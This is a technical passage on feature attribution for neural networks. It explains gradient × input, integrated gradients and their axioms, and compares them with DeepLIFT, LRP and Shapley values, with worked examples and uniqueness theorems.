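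None of the methods they compared can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The saturated function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) shows why. Deleting either feature alone doesn't change the output, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Deleting both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires their sum to be 1.

Since perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the change in the output. They averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features. Besides the methods in the table above and integrated gradients, they tested occlusion, which scores each feature by deleting it alone.

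The models were typical of 2017 or simpler, and none was a transformer. The image models included small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the larger classifier Inception V3. The two classifiers of film reviews were a shallow network and an LSTM, which reads the words in order.

Occlusion was best for very small sets, as its definition suggests, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features. Gradient × input had mixed results. In a digit classifier with tanh units, it came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the output. In the shallow review classifier, every method gave the same scores, and the correlation was close to perfect at almost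 every set size. That network had learned to treat each word almost independently of its context, yet its accuracy of 87.3% matched the LSTM's.

The test has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores scale, so scores that were all twice too large could still correlate perfectly. The test also deletes features by setting them to zero, which is the same reference point that gradient × input assumes. Good results on a nearly linear review classifier are also a poor guide to how the method performs on BERT, where it later did badly.

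### Zeros, saturation and echoes of the input

A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however large its gradient, so black pixels always score zero in images where black is coded as 0. Kindermans and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images coded this way. The plain gradient marked the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 as important, which makes sense because filling it in would turn the 4 into a 9. Gradient × input gave almost no weight to anything outside the strokes. If the same images are coded from −1 to 1, the background is no longer zero and can receive nonzero scores, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which shade to code as zero. Hesse and colleagues warn that features close to zero also tend to get misleadingly low scores.

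Gradient × input also doesn't solve saturation, because multiplying a derivative of zero by the input still gives zero. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) nevertheless write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that it can address the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, saw a possible case of saturation in 2016 with a network trained to recognize DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the single sequence they chose to show, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns.

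The third problem is that the picture may mostly be a copy of the input. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) describes the multiplication as applying a filter that doesn't depend on the model. If the derivatives were pure noise, the plain gradient would look like static, but multiplying it by a photograph would give a grainy version of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced Inception V3's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output. The outline of a bird was still visible in the gradient × input map after they randomized several blocks of layers. However, the signs of the scores lost their relation to the original ones almost immediately, so showing only absolute values hides the best evidence that something is wrong.

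A map's crispness can also come from the input. When Kindermans and colleagues added noise to digit images so that the background was no longer exactly zero, the gradient × input maps deteriorated as the noise increased, while the plain gradient maps stayed fairly stable. They attribute part of the original crispness to the zeros in the input. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a network trained on random labels still produced structured maps when the method multiplied by the input, and random-looking maps when it didn't.

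The input's values can dominate the scores for text as well as for images. The dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding is proportional to the embedding's length, so a token with a long embedding vector can get a high score even if the model's output depends on it only weakly.

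## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

Gradient × input uses only the slope at the input. It therefore misses features whose effect has saturated, and in a network with biases its scores don't add up to the output. Integrated gradients address both problems by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input, then multiplying the average by the change in the feature. As a reminder, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

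IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes about m times as much computation as a plain gradient. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 points are usually enough. If m = 1 and the baseline is zero, the only point is the input itself, and the sum is gradient × input.

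The network with a bias from the previous section, F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4), outputs 1 at the input (1, 3), but gradient × input gave scores of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). At the point (α, 3α) on this line, the input to the ReLU is 5α − 4, so the unit is off until α = 0.8 and on for the last fifth of the line. The derivatives are 0 while the unit is off and 2 and 1 while it is on, so their averages over the whole line are 0.4 and 0.2. Multiplying these by the changes in the features, 1 and 3, gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.

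With m = 4, only one of the four points lies in the last fifth, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.75. Their sum, 1.25, is too high, which means more points are needed.

The two saturated functions from earlier work the same way, again with a baseline of zero:

| Function and input | Where the slope is not zero | Average derivatives | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | First half of the line | 0.5 | 1 |
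| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) | First half of the line | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) at (1, 3) | Last fifth of the line | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

In a BERT classifier, adding up the scores for all the numbers in a token's vector gives one score per token and keeps the overall total the same. Taking the L2 norm instead would not preserve the total.

### Why axioms instead of tests

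Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted the existing tests of attribution methods. One test replaces the pixels with the highest attributions with random values and measures how far the model's score falls. But the altered images look unnatural, and the score may fall only because the network saw nothing like them in training. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box people have drawn around the object. This test penalizes a method for highlighting the background, even if the network uses it. In one of their images, of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

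Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017, could not think of a test that distinguished errors caused by altering the data from those caused by a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. So they started from properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method that satisfied them. By their own account, this rules out only errors that come from the method. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every network, but it doesn't show that the scores are useful or that the user chose a sensible baseline.

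They also gave examples of the method in use and checked one against the model itself. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a target such as a protein, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that the network didn't fully combine its information about atoms with its information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally.

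### The six axioms

Sensitivity(a) requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ, since nothing else can have changed the output. The plain gradient and gradient × input violate this axiom because of saturation.

Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU, violates the sensitivity axiom for a different reason. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Yet x₂ always scores zero, because guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at x₂'s ReLU.

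Sensitivity(b), which economists call "dummy", requires a score of zero for any feature that the function never depends on. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) defines this as a feature that makes no difference when changed, whatever the values of the other features. The axiom does not apply to a feature that is irrelevant for one input but matters for others.

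Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Each score is therefore in the same units as the output, so a score of 0.2 means that the feature accounts for a rise of 0.2 in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially valuable when the output is used as a number, such as an insurance premium. Completeness let them report that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%.

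They also state that completeness implies sensitivity(a), and Sarpong and Commey repeat this, but the implication also requires unchanged features to score zero. A method that always gave the whole difference in output to the first feature would be complete, but it would violate sensitivity(a) whenever changing only the second feature changed the output. Integrated gradients meet the condition because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for an unchanged feature.

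Linearity requires that if a model computes a weighted sum of two other models, aF₁ + bF₂, its scores are a times the scores for F₁ plus b times the scores for F₂. The explanation of an average of two models is then the average of their explanations. For the film-review classifier with two logits, the scores for the difference between the logits can be found by subtracting one logit's scores from the other's. The scores for a probability can't be found by combining the logits' scores in this way, because softmax is not linear.

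Symmetry preservation is about features that play the same role. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in sigmoid(x₁ + x₂). They must get equal scores whenever they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. (Sundararajan and colleagues also used this axiom to argue that the straight line is the only suitable path, a claim that later work disputed.)

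Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Training can produce different weights for the same function, for example when it starts from different initial weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues think explanations shouldn't depend on such differences. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without this axiom, scores may reflect unimportant details of a network's structure instead of its decisions.

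### Proving that integrated gradients satisfy them

The proof of completeness treats the output along the line as a function of α alone, g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)).

1. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.
2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′).
3. Integrating the sum in step 1 term by term gives the IG score of each feature, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

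The other axioms are even easier to prove. If the function doesn't depend on a feature, the derivative for that feature is zero everywhere on the line. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. Two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, and the formula uses nothing else about them. Symmetric features that start and end at the same values stay equal all along the line, so their derivatives are equal too.

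All of this assumes that the derivatives exist. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, the points where a unit switches on or off, but the integral still exists if the line crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example where the integral doesn't exist. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the whole line runs along a kink.

Software still returns scores in such a case. If it computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, as is common, the scores are 0 and 1. The equivalent formula ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives 1 and 0. These scores violate both symmetry preservation and implementation invariance, but only when two values are exactly tied along the whole line.

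Hesse and colleagues list which axioms each gradient method satisfies. The table below adds conditions to their list and assumes that the derivatives exist where each method needs them.

| Axiom | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | No | Not in general | Yes |
| Sensitivity(b) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
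| Completeness | No | With a zero baseline, for linear models and ReLU networks without biases | Yes, if m is large enough |
| Linearity | Yes, if signs are kept | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In ReLU networks without biases, gradient × input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline, so it satisfies all six axioms. A saliency map drops the gradient's signs, so it is the same for F and −F, which violates linearity.

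The plain gradient and gradient × input both preserve symmetry, though Sarpong and Commey do not credit them with it. If swapping two features never changes the output, then wherever the two have equal values, a small increase in either one has the same effect.

Satisfying more axioms doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task. Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon in that data.

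### Two networks that compute the same function

To show that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the networks give the same output. When x₁ is below 1, the input to each outer unit is zero or negative, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function, and at (3, 1) both output 1.

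With a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (3α, α). In both networks, the derivatives are 0 until the outer unit switches on at α = 0.5, and 1 and −1 after that. Their averages along the line are therefore 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the changes in the features, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule instead multiplies the contributions by the ratio from the previous section, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input.

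- In f, the features contribute 3 and −1 to the outer unit. What the unit receives rises from −1 to 1, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
- In g, the inner unit for x₁ receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, while its output rises from 0 to 2. The ratio of 2/3 reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2. The outer unit's ratio is 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

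The difference comes from where each network subtracts the 1. In f, the outer unit subtracts it, which shrinks the contributions of both features. In g, the subtraction happens before the network combines the features, so it affects only x₁. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT as implementation invariant under the Rescale rule, but this calculation uses that rule and gives different scores for f and g.

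LRP's result depends on how it treats biases. If each unit distributes its whole share among its inputs and none to the bias, LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT here, which are 1.5 and −0.5 for f and 2 and −1 for g. But the ε-LRP variant from the previous section, which includes biases in the division, equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. It gives 3 and −1 for both networks, so this pair is not a counterexample for that variant.

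### Should explanations ignore a network's structure?

Rewriting a network can change LRP's scores far more than this. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test on a grid of images in which each class output of the network VGG19 is connected to only one cell. Any score that a method gives to other cells for that output is an error. Inserting an extra linear layer that left the network's function unchanged caused LRP with the z⁺ rule, which distributes relevance only among positive contributions, to move nearly all of its scores to the disconnected cells.

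A simpler network shows how a rule of this kind can go wrong. Its output is x₁ + 100x₂ − 100x₂, with separate units computing the last two terms. These terms cancel, so the output doesn't depend on x₂. But at (1, 1), a rule that counts only positive contributions gives 100/101 of the credit to x₂.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) explains that rule-based methods treat a prediction as messages passed through the network, so the network's structure affects the scores by design. According to *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), knowledge of a network's internals allows more efficient or more diverse explanations. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits LRP with producing good explanations in one forward and one backward pass, and with avoiding shattered gradients.

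This view also has some experimental support. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) reports that DeepLIFT gave the best results in scoring a network's internal units and ran faster than a version of integrated gradients. But it also notes that DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance may be a reason not to use it.

Whether the axiom is desirable depends on what the explanation is supposed to explain. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the words of a review doesn't need to know which of two equivalent networks produced the output. But a faithful explanation should reflect how the model reaches its prediction, and integrated gradients can't reveal that f and g reach theirs through different steps.

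If a method responds to a network's structure, its users still need a reason to think that structure matters. Some structural differences clearly don't matter, such as whether batch normalization is a separate layer or part of the convolution before it. Many LRP users therefore merge such layers before computing the scores, a step called canonization. This removes only one source of arbitrary differences. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that LRP's rules for bilinear layers, which multiply two computed quantities as attention does, also violate implementation invariance.

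### Comparison with the Shapley value

The Shapley value is another way of dividing up an output, and it comes from the theory of cooperative games. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all n! possible orders:

Shapleyᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [F(features up to and including i) − F(features before i)]

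Features that come later in the order keep their baseline values. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. For other models they can disagree.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with integrated gradients on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). If x₁ is changed from its baseline value first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ is changed too, so x₂ gets all the credit for the rise to 1. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. Shapley values average the two orders, so each input scores 0.5. Integrated gradients follow the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is smaller than x₂. The derivative is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are also 1 and 0.

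Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the credit to one feature, because both are needed. Their RevealCancel rule for DeepLIFT handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives 0.5 to each feature.

They observed a similar problem in a network trained on simulated DNA, one of whose tasks was to recognize sequences containing two patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. Integrated gradients occasionally missed the relevance of TAL1, and applying RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. (The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, on data they designed.)

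The two scores measure different effects. At every point on the line, increasing x₂ slightly would not change the output, so a score of 0 is right for gradual changes. But removing x₂ altogether would bring the output down to 0. Words are either in a review or not, so measuring the effect of removing them seems more natural, and the Shapley value does this better.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, even though both satisfy versions of completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. As Sarpong and Commey explain, Shapley proved in 1953 that only one method satisfies all four. But his proof is about games in which each player is either in or out, while integrated gradients also use the outputs in between.

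The functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² give the same output whenever both features are 0 or 1. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are therefore 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. Integrated gradients also give 0.5 and 0.5 for x₁x₂, but 1/3 and 2/3 for x₁x₂². If the features can only be 0 or 1, that difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur.

In economics, Aumann and Shapley (1974) used the same formula as integrated gradients to divide the cost of a project among its participants according to their demands. Their theory assumes that each participant has a negligible effect on the total. Ancona and colleagues question how well this assumption fits models with few features, where a single feature can make a large difference.

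The strongest practical argument for integrated gradients is how little computation they need. Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the features, which Ancona and colleagues consider feasible only up to about 20–25 features. The eight tokens of "The plot was unwatchable" have 256 subsets, but a 100-token review has about 10³⁰.

Sampling some of the orders reduces the computation, but even one order takes one model run per feature, or 10,000 for an image of 100 × 100 pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the Shapley value's mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything in the training data. The same objection applies to integrated gradients, since a half-darkened photograph or a shrunken word vector may be just as unlike the training data.

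## Whether the axioms single out integrated gradients

Other methods might satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients are the natural choice. They claimed that only path methods satisfy all of implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients, which use the straight-line path, are the only path method that preserves symmetry. Neither claim is true as stated, but later researchers proved that integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies certain stronger axioms.

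### From cost sharing to path methods

The argument comes from economics. Suppose several departments share a telephone system whose total cost depends on how much each uses it. The method based on Aumann and Shapley's work, which uses the same formula as integrated gradients, treats all the demands as growing from zero to their actual levels in fixed proportions. For every unit it uses, each department pays the average marginal cost along the way. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) credits Billera, Heath and Raanan with turning the theory into a pricing method, which they applied to internal telephone rates in 1978.

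The demands could also grow in some other way, for example one after another. Each way is a path from zero to the actual demands, and different paths can divide the bill differently. For a network, a path γ(t) leads from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, and the score of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes. On a straight line, that rate is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives integrated gradients. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction.

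Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved the theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues relied on. Under Friedman's assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b) exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The Shapley value is one such average, with one path for each order in which the features can be switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed uniqueness only among methods that use a single path.

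### Paths that double back

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that Friedman's assumptions don't fit neural networks. In Friedman's setting, greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, and completeness then requires some negative scores.

Once negative scores are possible, paths that double back satisfy the axioms too. Lundstrom and colleagues use F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Their path makes a detour around the square:

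| Part of the path | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −1 |

The scores add up to 0, which is the true difference in output. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity(b) and linearity. But it can't be an average of monotone paths. Within this square the output never falls when either feature increases, so a monotone path from (0, 0) never gives a negative score.

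The same detour also gives a path method that is complete but violates sensitivity(a). Take F = x₁(1 − x₂), with the same baseline and input. The output rises from 0 to 1 and only x₁ differs between the baseline and the input, yet x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1. This is because the output rises only on the last part of the path, as x₂ returns to 0. It can't happen on a monotone path, where a feature that starts and ends at the same value stays at that value throughout.

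A defender of the original claim could reply that a path that doubles back is still a path. Sundararajan and colleagues describe their paths as monotone but leave this condition out of the formal definition. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the four axioms characterize averages of paths if both monotone and non-monotone paths are allowed. The conjecture needs a limit on the paths' length. For x₁x₂, every extra lap around the square adds 1 to one score and subtracts 1 from the other, so an average over longer and longer paths may not exist.

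Their remedy is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values, no score may be negative. The detour violates this. With the extra axiom, Friedman's result carries over to smooth models:

1. Shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases toward the input.
2. Add a linear function to the model that is steep enough for the sum never to decrease.
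3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum.
4. Subtract the linear function's scores, which are the same for every path.

This restores the class of monotone path methods and their averages, but that class includes integrated gradients, the Shapley value and infinitely many other methods.

### Bent paths that preserve symmetry

The claim about the straight line is partly right. For the function x₁x₂, the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, although the two features play the same role and have the same values. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove that a strictly monotone path gives such features equal scores for every symmetric function only if features that start equal and end equal stay equal along the whole path.

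But the axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Otherwise the path may bend. Lerma and Lucas construct such a path from p to q:

γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) − t(1 − t) × D × sign(qᵢ − pᵢ), with D = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)²

When the features have equal values at both ends, D is zero and the path is straight. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), D is 0.25 and the path bends. The scores for x₁x₂ are then about 0.23 and 0.27, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. (Lerma and Lucas describe these paths as monotone, which fails when D is larger than either feature's change. Capping D at the smaller change fixes this.)

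They admit that the construction is artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for giving them up. But economists already had a less artificial example in serial cost sharing, which Friedman lists among the common methods that come from paths. On its path, all demands grow at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its actual level. Equal demands therefore stay equal. For x₁x₂ at (1, 3), both features rise to 1 together and get 0.5 each, then x₂ continues alone to 3 and gets another 2. The scores are 0.5 and 2.5, while integrated gradients give 1.5 to each.

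*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that a path adapted to the model can also preserve symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original claim that only the straight path preserves symmetry for every function.

For text, symmetry preservation hardly restricts the path, because two numbers in a BERT input are almost never exactly equal, except when a word occurs twice and the analyst scores only the word embeddings.

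### Affine scale invariance

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found that strengthening the symmetry axiom still didn't single out the straight line. They succeeded by adding affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units or zero point leaves the scores unchanged, as long as the model and the baseline change to match. For example, the scores should stay the same when a model and its baseline are converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

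Serial cost sharing violates this axiom. If x₂ is measured in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes 3x₁x₂. The scores change from 0.5 and 2.5 to 1.5 each, even though only the units have changed.

Together, the two axioms force a straight line:

1. Rescale every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1. By affine scale invariance, the scores stay the same.
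2. All these features now start equal and end equal, so by symmetry preservation they must stay equal throughout. The path is therefore straight.
3. Undo the rescaling, which keeps the line straight.

Integrated gradients are therefore the only monotone single-path method with both properties. But the Shapley value has both properties too, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer a single path because it takes less computation, which is a good practical reason but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

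### Uniqueness without assuming a path

Three further theorems of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cover every method that scores features relative to a baseline, not only those that use a path. In each theorem, only integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms. The Shapley value satisfies all but one.

| Axiom that excludes the Shapley value | Other axioms in the theorem |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
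| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b); for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity |
| A rule for dividing monomials | Continuity of Taylor approximations |

Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features. It requires that, with a baseline of zero, the scores be proportional to the features' values. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (3, 1), integrated gradients satisfy this by giving 0.75 and 0.25. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to each feature, because either one alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1.

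Dividing credit three to one seems fair if the features are dollars in a joint investment, but equal credit is at least as reasonable if they stand for two words of praise in a review. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit, meaning a feature's score divided by its change from the baseline. If one feature's slope is no greater than another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, in the same model or a different one, then the first feature's score per unit must also be no greater than the second's. Features that haven't changed from the baseline must score zero.

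In the example, the two slopes are always equal, so the axiom requires equal scores per unit. Integrated gradients give 0.25 per unit for both features, while the Shapley value gives 0.17 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. The Shapley value satisfies a weaker version that compares the same feature in two models, so only the comparison between different features excludes it.

### Dividing x₁¹⁰⁰x₂

A monomial is a product of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn ask how to divide this one between its features when both are 2 above the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Both features equal 2α along the straight line, so integrated gradients give

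IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 100(2α)⁹⁹ × 2α dα = (100/101) × 2¹⁰¹

IG₂ = 2 × ∫₀¹ (2α)¹⁰⁰ dα = (1/101) × 2¹⁰¹

For any monomial, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature a share equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, this is a split of 100 to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both are nonzero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the 100 to 1 split equitable, since x₁ supplies 100 of the 101 factors.

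The example is less one-sided than they suggest. As with min(x₁, x₂), the better answer depends on whether the question is about gradual changes or removing a feature. Raising x₁ by 1% multiplies the output by 2.7, compared with 1.01 for x₂, but removing either feature makes the output zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn go from monomials to whole models by writing a smooth function as a Taylor series, which is a sum of monomials. Their continuity axiom requires the scores for the partial sums to approach the scores for the model as terms are added. They have to assume that the series converges everywhere between the baseline and the input, which can fail even for ordinary models. For example, the series for the sigmoid around 0 converges only for logits between −π and π. At a logit of 4, the partial sums diverge, and so do their integrated gradients.

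### Which axioms suit word embeddings?

Non-decreasing positivity is hard to object to, because a negative score would make little sense when no move toward the input lowers the output.

Affine scale invariance suits embeddings too, because their numbers have no natural units. But it covers only changes to one number at a time, and the choice of axes may be just as arbitrary as the choice of units. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a stronger requirement for the vectors inside a network. If the axes are rotated so that the vector lies along one of them, that axis must get the whole score. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline meet this requirement. Rotation also leaves a token's total score unchanged, since the score is the dot product of the token's change from the baseline and its average gradient.

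Apollo Research argues that this requirement singles out integrated gradients. But its proof sketch applies Friedman's theorem to networks in the same way as the 2017 paper, so it has the same gap. The rotation requirement also doesn't rule out every version of the Shapley value, because scores from switching whole token vectors on and off don't depend on the axes either.

Proportionality is harder to justify. Combined with affine scale invariance, it applies to any model whose output depends only on a weighted sum of the features, such as a logistic classifier. The features' scores for the predicted probability must then be proportional to their contributions to the weighted sum. This is a sensible convention for a logistic classifier, but BERT's output doesn't depend only on a weighted sum of its features.

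Symmetric monotonicity compares one unit of one embedding number with one unit of another, and it isn't clear why those units should be comparable. Telephone minutes are comparable, and charging the same price for each has an obvious appeal. The rule for monomials is even harder for a user to judge, because few people have a view on how to divide a term of degree 101 in the Taylor series of BERT's logit.

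### Do transformer layers qualify?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems cover networks built from ReLUs and analytic layers. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point. The layers they list include fully connected, residual, max and softmax layers, but not attention or layer normalization.

Attention is analytic because it consists of products, sums and softmax, which are all analytic. Layer normalization divides by the square root of a variance, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that a quotient of analytic functions is analytic wherever the denominator isn't zero. Software adds a small constant to the variance, which keeps the denominator positive even for an all-zero vector, so layer normalization is analytic too. BERT's activation function, GELU, is a smooth relative of ReLU and is also analytic.

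BERT is smooth as a function from its embeddings to its logits, so kinks are not a problem. Models that send each token to a few selected subnetworks may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, because their output can jump where the selection changes.

Assuming smoothness also fixes a flaw in the original argument for completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase function meets this condition. It rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give a score of 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness between any two points has an upper limit, provided that derivatives exist almost everywhere along the path.

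### Recent views of the characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They think the additional axioms indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients are preferable, and they don't claim to have proved that integrated gradients are the best method.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider two of the original axioms, completeness and sensitivity(b), too restrictive, because together they fix every score for any model that uses a single feature. They keep linearity and add a continuity condition. Every method that satisfies both is a weighted integral of the model's outputs over the input space, but the two conditions don't determine the weights. One choice of weights scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range.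 The weaker axioms thus admit more methods, and the user has to choose among them on other grounds.

Sarpong and Commey think the case for integrated gradients is stronger because several sets of axioms lead to the same formula. They also warn that the method still rests on assumptions, because each characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This last claim is too strong, because although the theorem based on symmetry and affine scale invariance limits the comparison to single monotone paths, the other three theorems derive the straight line from their axioms.

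All four take the baseline as given. For the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each feature from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second from (1, 0). Both results satisfy the axioms.

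## What complete and linear scores cannot reveal about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores of any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting what a model would do if a feature changed. People often use attributions to make such predictions.

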